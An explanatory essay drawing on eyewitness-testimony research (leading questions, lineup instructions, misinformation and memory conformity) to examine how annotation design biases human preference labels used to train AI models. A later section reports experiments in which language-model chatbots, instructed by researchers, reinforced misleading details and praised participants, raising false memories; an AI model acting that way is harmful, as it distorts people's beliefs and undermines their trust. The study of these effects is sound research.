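# What the psychology of eyewitness testimony teaches about human judgments as training signal

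## What do a witness and an annotator have in common?

Eyewitness testimony is a person's account, given to the police or a court, of an event they saw. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since about 1900, mainly to find out why honest people report things that did not happen or pick out the wrong person. Annotation is a newer kind of reporting, in which companies that build AI systems pay or ask people, called annotators, to label items, rate outputs or choose the better of two answers. The companies use these judgments to train and test their models.

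A witness and an annotator both answer someone else's question, usually in good faith, and somebody then acts on the answer without knowing what produced it. How the questioner asks can change the answer, and testimony researchers have measured by how much. The two tasks also differ, most obviously in that a witness reports from memory, so a finding about witnesses may not hold for annotators.

### A century of testimony research

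In *On the Witness Stand* (1908), the Harvard psychologist Hugo Münsterberg described his own mistakes under oath. After burglars broke into his house, he testified that they had come in through a cellar window, packed a clock in wrapping paper and dripped candle wax on the second floor. In fact they had broken the lock of the cellar door, the clock was in a tablecloth and the wax was in the attic. He attributed some of the errors to suggestion. The police and everyone in the house assumed the burglars had used the window, so he never considered the door. He argued that courts watch for lies and overlook sincere error.

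Münsterberg also reported an experiment in the Berlin seminar of the criminologist Franz von Liszt. Two students acted out a rehearsed quarrel in which one drew a revolver and it went off. Von Liszt asked the other students for written accounts, some at once and some up to a week later. To score them, he divided the event into fourteen parts and counted omissions, additions and alterations as mistakes. The best account was 26% wrong and the worst 80%. At a scientific meeting in Göttingen, a clown and a man with a revolver burst into the hall. The audience consisted of jurists, psychologists and physicians, but only six of their forty written reports contained no false statement.

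Lawyers received the book badly. In the 1970s psychologists returned to the subject with controlled experiments. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed in 1974 that changing a single verb in a question could raise people's estimates of a car's speed. Robert Buckhout had a television channel broadcast a staged purse-snatching that showed the thief's face for about 3.5 seconds, followed by a lineup of six men. Of the 2,145 viewers who called in, about as many chose each of two innocent men as chose the thief.

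The American psychologist Gary Wells introduced the idea from that decade with the most direct use for annotation design. *Applied Eyewitness-Testimony Research* (Wells, 1978) separates system variables, which the authorities control, from estimator variables, which they do not. The instructions to a witness and the structure of a lineup are system variables, while the lighting at the scene is an estimator variable. Knowing about the lighting can help a court decide afterwards how far to trust a witness. Wells thought research on system variables was generally more useful because it can prevent mistakes, for example by improving the instructions.

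An AI company has more system variables than the police do. It writes the instructions and lays out the screen, but it also picks its annotators, sets the pace of the work and can send the same item to another annotator. The main things it can't control are the difficulty of the item and what the annotator brings to it.

Laboratory work did not show how much such mistakes contribute to wrongful convictions. From 1989, DNA testing gave part of the answer. In *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads*, Wells, Small and colleagues (1998) examined the first 40 people in the United States whom DNA cleared after a conviction, and found that eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 36 of them. In the Innocence Project's longer list, *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989 – 2020)*, the share is 69% of 375 people. After the Innocence Project stopped its national count, the Wilson Center for Science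 and Justice at Duke University added 80 cases, for a total of 455. The 69% covers only the first 375, because the report on them by the center's faculty director, Garrett's *Confession Contamination and DNA Exonerations, 1989-2025* (2026), deals with false confessions.

These figures don't measure how often witnesses err, because nobody has counted the correct identifications. DNA can also clear people only when the culprit left biological traces, as in many rapes, and those cases often rested on the victim's identification. MSUToday (2025) reported mistaken identification in 26% of all US exonerations in 2024.

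### The lineup as an experiment

In a lineup, the police show a witness several people, or more often their photographs, and ask whether the culprit is among them. One is the suspect, whom the police think may be guilty, and the others are fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. 86% of the 187 US agencies that answered a 2020 survey by the National Policing Institute used arrays of photographs.

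The witness can choose the suspect, a filler or nobody. The police know at once that a filler is the wrong choice, but they cannot be sure the suspect is the right one, because the suspect may be innocent. Researchers call a lineup culprit-present if it contains the person who committed the crime and culprit-absent if it does not. In a real case, the police cannot tell which kind they have. Researchers therefore stage a crime in front of volunteers. Because the researchers know who did it, they can build both kinds of lineup and count the errors.

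Wells and his colleague Elizabeth Luus proposed in 1990 that a lineup is like an experiment. As Wells and colleagues restate the analogy, the police hypothesize that the suspect is the culprit. They collect photographs, decide where to place the suspect's, instruct the witness, show the lineup and record the answer. Then they decide whether the answer changes their view of the suspect. The officer is the experimenter and the witness is the subject. The analogy is useful because psychologists already knew a good deal about how experimenters spoil their own results. It also extends to annotation.

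| Part of an experiment | Lineup | Annotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | Officer who shows the lineup | Company or data vendor that sets the task |
| Subject | Witness | Annotator |
| Hypothesis | The suspect is the culprit | One answer is better, or a suggested label is right |
| Materials | Photographs of the suspect and fillers | A prompt and the answers to it |
| Design | Choice of fillers, position of the suspect | Choice of answers to compare, their order on the screen |
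| Instructions | What the officer tells the witness | Guidelines, worked examples, the question itself |
| Data | Choice of suspect, filler or nobody | Choice, rating or label |
| Interpretation | Is the case against the suspect stronger? | What should the model learn from this? |

The hypothesis is the part of the comparison that fits least well. An officer who runs a lineup always has a suspect, but a company that pairs two answers from the same model may not know which is better or care which wins. The company does have a hypothesis when it compares its new model with an old one, or when it checks the annotator with a gold question, an item with a known answer hidden among the others. A pre-annotation, which is a label that a machine or another person suggested beforehand, shows the annotator the hypothesis before they answer, much as if the officer had pointed at the suspect's photograph.

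Wells and colleagues list ways an experiment can go wrong. Several probably have counterparts in annotation, though these are inferred from the analogy, not found in studies of annotators. Pressing a witness to choose somebody is like giving an annotator a form with no button for a tie. Police who give weight to an identification of the suspect but ignore a witness who identifies nobody are like a company that discards the annotators who disagree with it.

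The list also includes a missing control group. Researchers can ask people who never saw the crime to pick out the suspect, and if they succeed, something in the lineup reveals who the suspect is. A company could cheaply run the same check on annotation by showing people the two answers without the prompt. If they preferred the same answer as often as annotators who had read the prompt, the preference could have little to do with how well the answer met the request.

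Wells and colleagues concede one weakness in the analogy. An experimenter can keep testing subjects until chance is an unlikely explanation of the result, but a crime may have only one witness. An AI company is closer to the experimenter, since it can recruit more annotators. How much this helps depends on the kind of error annotators make and on what the company does with their answers.

### From a choice to a score

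Much of the human data used to train language models consists of preference pairs, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and nobody can write human preferences down as an exact formula. Some annotators also rate how strongly they prefer the answer they picked. In early work, researchers at Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, but they reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers before training.

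The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Annotators rank a model's outputs. If several people have ranked the same output, the developers combine the rankings, for example by majority. They then train a reward model, a separate model that scores any output. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

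To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. During training, the reward model scores both answers in each pair, and the formula gives the probability of the choice the annotator made. The developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices across many pairs as probable as possible.

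For a pair that many people have judged, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share who preferred A. If 80% preferred A, the gap is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. In practice a pair may have only one or a few labels, and the reward model learns what the preferred answers have in common across many pairs. The training data records the choices but not the reasons for them, so a choice that an annotator made for a bad reason counts as much as any other.

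By 2026, human annotators share this work with AI models, which make a growing part of the comparisons. Where an answer is simply right or wrong, as in much of mathematics, developers can generate the pairs automatically. Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and machine work in the latest models is unknown. Professional workforces still produce data for the most popular models, and people write many of the prompts and the most difficult tasks. Ordinary users contribute when they click a thumb up or down, or choose between two replies. Visitors to Arena, a public website, vote between pairs of answers, and their votes are used to compare models. Coyne points out that even when an AI makes the comparisons, people may have chosen the principles it applies.

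### Random and systematic error

Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer answer A when they pay attention, but one label in ten is reversed at random because someone misclicked or got distracted. The recorded share for A is then 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74, and the gap that the reward model learns shrinks from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A still scores higher, and the better answer in any pair will do so as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

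More labels help with this kind of error. The recorded share is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way with 100 labels, and by less than one with 10,000. A company that has estimated the rate of flips, perhaps from gold questions, can also reverse the shrinkage: (0.74 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.80.

Adding more annotators does not remove systematic error. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has a cue unrelated to quality, such as extra length, that adds 0.7 to the log-odds of its being chosen. Annotators will prefer that answer 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)) = 67% of the time. Ten thousand annotators will produce the same 67% as a hundred, with less uncertainty. A majority vote makes the error worse. If 101 such annotators judge independently, the majority will favour the answer with the cue more than 99.9% of the time.

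The cue can also reverse a ranking. If the answer with the cue is actually worse by 0.5, the cue still gives it a net advantage of 0.2, and it wins 55% of the comparisons. The reward model learns to give points for the cue, so the language model learns to produce it.

The 10% and the 0.7 are only illustrations, but Lambert names several real candidates for such a cue, including length, formatting, the opening words of an answer and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. A company can turn some systematic errors into random ones. If annotators favour the answer on the left, randomly swapping the two sides spreads the advantage over both answers, leaving only some shrinkage. Swapping doesn't remove bias from length, because an answer is equally long on either side.

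Agreement between witnesses raises the same difficulty. In 32% of the misidentification cases on the Innocence Project's list, different witnesses had identified the same innocent person. Five witnesses identified Kirk Bloodsworth, who was convicted of murder and rape in 1985 and later cleared by DNA evidence. Witnesses who erred independently would tend to pick different people. When five agree on the wrong man, it is more likely that something misled them all, perhaps his resemblance to the culprit or a flaw in the procedure. A jury may still treat their testimony as five independent pieces of evidence.

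### Differences between the two tasks

A witness has only a memory, which fades and can change with later information, while an annotator can usually reread the item. We therefore need more evidence before applying findings about how memories change to annotation. But annotators also rely on memory when they compare two long answers, because they have to keep the first in mind while reading the second.

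People also make mistakes about things in front of them. Münsterberg showed Harvard students pairs of coloured paper squares and gave them ample time to write down which looked darker. When shown a dark blue and a much lighter grey, about a fifth of the students wrote that the grey was darker. He concluded that they had answered from their idea of grey as a dark colour rather than from what they saw. The task closely resembles an annotator's comparison, since the students had both items in view and were not rushed.

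In another test in the same series, Münsterberg stared at a colour wheel in his right hand while his left hand wrote, took out his watch and opened a cigarette box. Eighteen of a hundred students noticed nothing the left hand did. Fourteen of those eighteen had also called the grey darker, when about four would be expected by chance. These were lecture-room demonstrations, and he reported them in a popular book without the detail needed to check them. But they suggest that a person who goes by expectation in one task may do so in another, and having more people of the same kind judge an item would not remove that error.

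An annotator can also make thousands of judgments, whereas a witness may make only one identification that counts. The company can therefore measure an annotator's habits by repeating items or inserting gold questions, whose answers it already knows. The police can't do this with a witness. But annotators can also work out what the company wants, particularly if it removes people whose answers diverge too much, and they may tire or settle into shortcuts over a long day. A badly worded instruction can affect every label in an annotation project, while one in a police station affects a single case.

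The biggest difference between a witness and an annotator is that a witness either identifies the person who committed the crime or does not, whereas there may be no fact about which of two poems is better. Some annotators may also have no settled preference to report. Even on factual questions, the chosen answer in a preference pair is only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. In one, the extension model, they stand in for the system's designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT in 2022 wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used agreement with their own judgments to select annotators. Under the extension model, designers can overrule a label they think is wrong.

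In the evidence model, annotators give the designers new information, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this model because the researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. In the authority model, annotators' judgments count because of who the annotators are. A representative group acts like a small legislature, and its decision can give the designers a reason to act even if no correct answer exists.

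What counts as an error depends on the role. For extension, an error is a departure from the designers' view, and gold questions written by the designers measure that departure. For evidence about facts, an error is a departure from the facts, and agreement between annotators is some sign of accuracy. For evidence about a community's opinions, disagreement is part of the result. Coyne advises against using gold questions and agreement scores there, and would keep the percentages instead of a majority verdict. He also advises against both checks under the authority model.

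A witness gives evidence about a fact, so testimony research should apply most readily to annotators who do the same, for instance when they check whether a statement is true. When annotators express tastes or exercise authority instead, there is no independent fact to check their answers against, so researchers cannot count errors in the same way. Researchers can still test for influence by swapping the positions of the two answers. If annotators then change their choice, the layout has affected the result, even when the choice is theirs to make.

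Companies often leave annotators' role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators were told to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this left open whether to apply the company's standard, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

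## Can the wording of a question change the answer?

A vague instruction leaves annotators to work out what the company wants to know, but a pointed one can push them towards an answer, sometimes with a single word. Psychologists have measured this effect in witnesses since the 1970s and still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for annotation because only some of the explanations depend on a fading memory.

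### A verb and a road sign

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident in their own words and then answered a list of questions. One question asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other. Nine students read the question with the verb "hit", and four other groups of nine each read a different verb in its place.

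| Verb in the question | Average estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| contacted | 31.8 |

Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students estimated those speeds poorly. On average, they put the 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph and the two 40 mph crashes at 39.7 and 36.1 mph. Doubling the actual speed hardly changed their estimates, although changing the verb in the question moved them by up to 9 mph.

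Loftus and Palmer saw two possible reasons. A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 may take "smashed" as a hint to go higher, without remembering anything differently. Or the verb may change the memory, in which case the student might also remember other things that go with a violent crash. To find out, they showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and didn't ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, though there was none in the film. Sixteen students in the "smashed" group said they had, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group that wasn't asked about speed.

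The "smashed" group reported glass more often than the "hit" group even when their speed estimates were similar. Among students who had guessed 6–10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group and 9% of the "hit" group reported glass. The "smashed" group gave higher estimates overall and may have inferred from them that there must have been glass, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. These subgroups were small, though the difference ran the same way at every speed.

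Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, hid a false detail inside a question about something else. They showed 195 students a series of slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the rest saw a yield sign. They were later asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign", or at the yield sign in the other version of the question. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, the students looked at both versions of the slide and picked the one they thought they had seen. Of those whose question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

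Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with about 59,000 participants, reports a substantial average loss of accuracy of 0.735 standard deviations. The results vary so much across studies that the name may cover several related effects.

### Four explanations

Loftus and Palmer thought that what people see and what they hear later merge into one memory, so that they can no longer tell the two apart. A second explanation is that people keep both pieces of information but confuse their sources, and so believe they saw a sign that they only read about. A third is that they never noticed the sign and fill the gap with the only one mentioned to them. Finally, they may remember the right sign but go along with the questioner because they assume the questioner knows.

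In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out that the usual test can't show whether a misleading question changed witnesses' memories or only their answers. Suppose witnesses have to choose which of two signs they saw, and 40% remember. If the other 60% guess, half of them will be right, so 70% of all answers will be correct. Now suppose a misleading question names the wrong sign, and two thirds of those who don't remember choose it for that reason. The remaining 20% still guess, and the total falls to 40% + 10% = 50%. Accuracy has dropped by 20 points although nobody's memory has changed.

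McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. People who had seen a hammer and then read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench. If reading about the screwdriver had damaged their memory of the hammer, they should have done worse than people who hadn't been misled, but they did about as well.

There is also evidence that people aren't just going along with the questionnaire. In another experiment by Loftus and colleagues, 17 people chose the wrong sign after reading about it in a questionnaire. The experimenters then explained the study's purpose and asked each person which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Only 12% said they had seen one sign and read about the other. This is suggestive, but some people may have been reluctant to contradict an answer they had just given.

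Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested the point more directly. They repeated the 1978 design online, using a car accident filmed in a video game and false statements from other supposed witnesses. In one version, they had people bet points on their answers according to how confident they were, to discourage them from just going along with the false statements. The effect shrank but did not disappear. In another version, the misleading information came before the accident instead of after it and had no effect. That fits the idea that later information overwrites or blocks the earlier memory, although the unusual order may itself have made the difference.

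So some of the misinformation effect comes from witnesses going along with the suggestion, and some comes from their memory. The mix probably varies with the situation. A witness who saw little has more gaps to fill, and one who depends on the questioner has more reason to agree.

### When the item is still on the screen

Being able to reread the item removes much, but not all, of the risk from altered memories and confused sources. Suppose an annotator reads a long report, then checks a model-written summary of it. A claim that appears only in the summary may feel familiar, and the annotator may believe it came from the report. Having the report open helps only if they go back to look.

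An annotator who doesn't know the answer can fill the gap with what the question suggests. If the form asks how serious the error in the second paragraph is, an annotator who could not follow that paragraph has no reason to doubt that it contains one. Annotators can also go along with a suggestion without relying on memory at all, and those who want to keep the job have a motive to do so. The first of Loftus and Palmer's two explanations also applies in full, because wording can sway someone hesitating between 4 and 5 on a scale of harmfulness just as it can sway a student hesitating between 30 and 40 mph.

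These are inferences from the explanations, but two other findings about witnesses make them more worrying. *The history of an idea*, a review by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which false details had a stronger effect when people encountered them three times instead of once. Annotators may see the same guideline beside every item for weeks. A suggestion also need not be subtle. *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?* (Loftus, 2025) discusses a replication by O'Donnell and Chan that did not support the earlier finding that people resist blatant errors.

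One meta-analysis that the review cites found that warning witnesses after they had received misinformation cut its effect by nearly half on average, although some of the studies found no benefit. Warnings about a particular detail worked better than general ones. If a company discovers a misleading example in its guidelines, it should therefore tell annotators exactly what was wrong with it. It can also discard the affected labels and collect new ones.

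### "The culprit may or may not be present"

A question such as "Which of these men did it?" implies that one of them did. Police can correct this by telling the witness that the culprit may or may not be in the lineup. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested the effect in 1981 with students who had watched a staged act of vandalism. When the culprit was absent, 78% of the witnesses picked an innocent person if the instructions implied he was there, compared with 33% if the instructions said he might not be.

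In *Social Influence in Eyewitness Recall*, Steblay (1997) combined the results of experiments on lineup instructions. Instructions implying that the culprit was in the lineup made witnesses much less accurate when the culprit was absent, but had almost no effect on average when the culprit was present. Warning witnesses that the culprit might be absent therefore seemed to protect innocent people without letting guilty ones escape. But Steven Clark reanalyzed the same studies in 2005 and found that the biased instructions had also increased correct identifications, so a fair instruction loses some of them.

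Clark's result is what we would expect if the instruction mainly affects the response criterion, which is how strong the evidence must feel before a person chooses. A witness who demands a closer match will pick fewer innocent people but also fewer guilty ones. The warning is still worth giving, because a false identification can send someone to prison.

Many annotation questions have the same form. "Which answer is better?" implies that one of them is, and "Mark the errors in this answer" implies that there are some. A company could tell annotators that the answers may be equally good, or that there may be no errors. If annotators behave like witnesses, they will then report fewer imaginary errors but miss more real ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. A company screening medical advice for dangerous mistakes may prefer false alarms to missed errors.

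### Open questions first

Interviewers can also avoid suggesting an answer by putting as little information as possible in the question. The cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s, follows this principle. The interviewer asks the witness to think back to the surroundings and their own state of mind, then to report everything, however trivial, and doesn't interrupt. The interviewer asks specific questions only afterwards, and these follow up what the witness has already mentioned. The witness may also go through the event in a different order. In experiments, people recall considerably more correct details this way than in an ordinary police interview, and slightly more wrong ones.

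A leading question can still influence people who have already answered an open one. Loftus and Palmer's students had all written a free account before they read the verb, and it still influenced them. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* likewise found that testing people's memory after the event made no reliable difference to the effect. Asking the open question first still helps, because it puts an answer on record before later questions can suggest anything.

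An annotation form could work the same way. The annotator would first read the model's answer and write what, if anything, is wrong with it. The checklist of faults would appear on the next screen, and the annotator could not go back to edit the written comment. If annotators tick "condescending tone" far more often than they mention tone unprompted, the checklist may be producing some of the complaints. It may also be reminding them of a real fault they had overlooked, just as a specific question can help a witness. Comparing the two sets of answers would at least show the company which complaints to investigate. Written comments are slow to write and hard to convert into training data, so a company might ask for them on only a small share of items.

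### Rewording the question for annotators

Experiments on people who label data are much rarer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues ran several for *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a simple game instead of text. In the game, a vehicle moves across a grid. It loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. After learning these rules, people watched pairs of short paths and said which path in each pair they preferred.

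People who agree about the points can still prefer different paths. Suppose the vehicle starts ten squares from the goal. On path A, it spends five moves collecting three coins and ends up thirteen squares away. On path B, it drives five squares straight towards the goal. Path A has earned −5 + 3 = −2 points and path B −5, so someone who adds up the points so far prefers A. But from the end of path A, the vehicle can finish with only −2 − 13 + 50 = 35 points, compared with 40 from path B, so someone who judges the quality of the driving prefers B. If these scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, the first person picks A 95% of the time and the second less than 1%.

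The developers have to assume one of these rules when they train a reward model, and if they assume the wrong one, they misread the choices. Most researchers assume that people add up the points, a rule called partial return. The alternative, regret, measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people use the assumed rule, rather than trying to guess which rule people already use.

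First they displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling people to use the number. With about 40 people in each group, both displays clearly moved choices towards the matching rule. A real project could not do this, because it would need to know the scores it is trying to learn. Next they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group, and this also worked for both. When the trained people then moved to a different game, the effect lasted for partial return but not for regret, which is harder to calculate. People trained in regret also found it harder to stay focused.

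Finally, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question. Nine people read "Which path do you prefer?", nine read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine read "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording shifted choices slightly towards partial return. The third shifted them towards regret, but by too little to rule out chance. In a version of the game that involved luck, they tried "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to direct attention to where the vehicle would end up. The clearest effect of that wording was an unintended shift towards regret.

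In the original game, reward models trained on answers to either reworded question produced near-best play more often than those trained on answers to the neutral question. So even a small shift in people's answers may be useful when it brings the answers closer to what the developers assume. But each group had only nine or ten people, so one unusual person can make a large difference.

In the experiment with the verbs, "smashed" and "hit" were two ways of asking for the same fact, so the difference between the answers was an error. In these experiments, "better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" ask for different things, so someone who answers them differently is only following instructions. Yet people responded surprisingly weakly to the change in wording. A company that rewrites its guidelines may find that many annotators keep applying their old standard, and it would need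 training or worked examples to change that. A counterpart to Loftus and Palmer's experiment would vary a word that should make no difference, using the texts that annotators actually judge.

### What annotators believe about the model

Instructions also give annotators information about the system they are helping to train. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to help improve a self-driving car by choosing between the two videos in each of a series of pairs. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both drove legally. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither.

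In each group, 46 people passed the attention checks. Those who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than those who had seen the good driving. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person who saw the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person was. However, neither group differed reliably from the control group, and the analysis used only answers people gave with extreme confidence. The result is evidence that beliefs about a system can affect preferences, but not strong evidence of how much.

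The influence is sometimes legitimate, because the best choice can depend on the agent's skill. A fast route along a cliff is good for an excellent driver and bad for a clumsy one. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent that made a random move half the time. It scored −8.45 when the labels assumed a perfect agent and −7.36 when they assumed its real error rate. But an agent with a 10% error rate did better when the labels assumed perfection. Still, annotators probably need some idea of what the model can do, and they will form their own if the company doesn't give them one.

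Telling people they are training a system can change what they choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow.

### When the model asks the questions

An annotator may chat with a model before rating it. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) examined how such a conversation can affect a witness. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions mentioned where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. Of the groups that answered questions, one used an ordinary form, one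 used a chatbot that only read out the questions, and one used a language-model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and reinforce them.

| Interview | False details remembered at once | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details. The scripted chatbot did not do reliably more damage than the form, so putting the questions in a chat window seems to matter little. When someone agreed about the camera near the car, the language model also told them they were right, described what the camera might have recorded and praised their attention to detail. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of misleading questions and flattering feedback.

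In the follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of the article. The abstract says the misleading summary also increased false memories, but *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Hedrih also reports that the people misled by the chatbot were the least confident in their memories. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, the misleading interviews had made people more confident in their false memories.

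This resembles an ordinary annotation task in which someone reads a source, discusses it with a model and then rates the model's accuracy. If the model misstates the source, it may change the memory that the rater uses to judge it. In both experiments the researchers had told the chatbot to mislead or to agree, so the figures don't show how often a model would do this unprompted. But a company can easily guard against it by keeping the source on the screen and asking raters to find the passage that supports each claim. It could also give the transcript to someone who took no part in the conversation.

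### Wording rules for annotators

The rule that seems most likely to carry over to annotation is that a question shouldn't presuppose its answer. A form should ask whether a model's answer contains an error before it asks where the error is or how serious it is. The evidence from witnesses is strong, and two of the causes, filling gaps and going along, apply equally to someone who has the item in view. But it seems nobody has tested the rule directly on people who compare or rate a model's answers. Telling annotators that there may be no error or no better answer also appears untested, and it helps only if the form lets them say so.

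Stating the standard to apply was tested directly in the grid game, where wording alone had a small effect. Describing the model's abilities has also been tested directly, with the limits already mentioned. All the evidence for asking an open question before a checklist comes from interviews with witnesses.

A company can fill these gaps itself by giving two wordings to randomly chosen halves of its annotators and comparing the results. Some of the difference will be noise, since people also rate reworded versions of the same prompt inconsistently. Suppose one wording leads annotators to choose the longer answer 50% of the time and another 55%. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a shift of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 in the gap between the two answers' scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need nearly 1,600 independent judgments for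 each wording, and more if each annotator supplies many of them.

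## What happens when people see another answer before giving their own?

Another witness can supply an answer outright, whereas a leading question only hints at one. Witnesses often compare accounts before they speak to the police. *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses* (Gabbert, Wright and colleagues, 2012) cites an Australian survey of students who had seen a crime along with other people, 86% of whom had discussed it with another witness. Annotators are in a similar position when they are shown a pre-annotation or a colleague's label. In both cases, whoever collects the answers may mistake a repeated answer for independent confirmation.

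### Pairs who saw different films

In *Memory conformity* (2003), the psychologists Gabbert, Memon and Allan had pairs of people watch a crime on film. Each partner saw the same events from a different angle, including details that the other could not see. Some pairs then talked about what they had seen, while the others were not allowed to. Everyone then took a memory test alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that they had heard from their partner but had not seen. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

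The partner had seen the detail, so repeating it could make an account more complete. But a detective who heard it from both people would think two witnesses had seen it. In a real case the detail may also be wrong. After a man murdered the Swedish foreign minister, Anna Lindh, in September 2003, the witnesses waited together in a small room until officers could interview them. One told the others that the attacker had worn a camouflage-patterned military jacket. Several described this jacket to the police, who searched the area for it and included it in a national alert. Surveillance footage showed that the killer had worn a grey hooded sweatshirt.

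Talking to other witnesses can also change an identification. In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues describe the investigation into the murder of the British television presenter Jill Dando. Sixteen witnesses viewed a lineup containing the suspect, Barry George, and only one picked him. She then shared a taxi home with other witnesses and discussed her choice. One of them had not been confident enough to pick anyone at the lineup, but after the taxi ride she felt "95% sure" that George was the man she had seen. A jury convicted him, and a court later overturned the conviction.

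### Deferring and avoiding disagreement

A witness may repeat another person's account because they think that person is more likely to be right, which psychologists call informational influence. Or they may privately disagree but prefer not to say so, which is normative influence. Hearing the other account may also change the witness's memory, as a misleading question can.

Letting people answer in private can separate deference from politeness, because someone who only wanted to avoid an argument should then go back to their own view. In a 2008 experiment, Wright and colleagues found large conformity effects in both secret and public answers, so politeness can't be the whole explanation. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* uses the same comparison to measure two kinds of influence. Volunteers gave estimates on a scale after confederates,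 people secretly working for the researchers, had answered too high or too low. The shift in private answers measures informational influence, and any extra shift in public answers measures normative influence.

In 1996, Robert Baron and colleagues separated two reasons for conforming, wanting to agree with others and wanting to be right, by changing how much a mistake seemed to matter. Volunteers picked a culprit from a lineup alongside a confederate who gave wrong answers. Some thought the police and courts would use the results, and others thought they were helping with a pilot study. When the task was easy, those who thought the results mattered followed the confederate less often, because they knew the right answer and were less willing to give a wrong one just to agree. When the task was hard, they followed the confederate more often, because they wanted to be right and did not trust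 their own memory.

In another experiment, Gabbert, Memon and Wright showed both members of each pair some pictures for the same length of time, but told them that one had seen the pictures for twice as long. Those who thought they had had less time were more likely to adopt their partner's account. When the researchers later asked where the borrowed details had come from, participants correctly named their partner for about half and said they had seen the other half themselves. Asking witnesses whether they saw a detail themselves is therefore a weak safeguard against borrowed details.

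Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues (2024), in *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories*, recorded the conversations of 36 pairs whose members had watched different versions of a film about a thieving electrician. He put on a red cap in one version and a black cap in the other. People who did not question a partner's wrong detail usually got that detail wrong later, when they answered alone. Those who had questioned it usually got it right. Questioning a detail may protect the memory of it, but people who remember a detail well are also more likely to question a wrong version.

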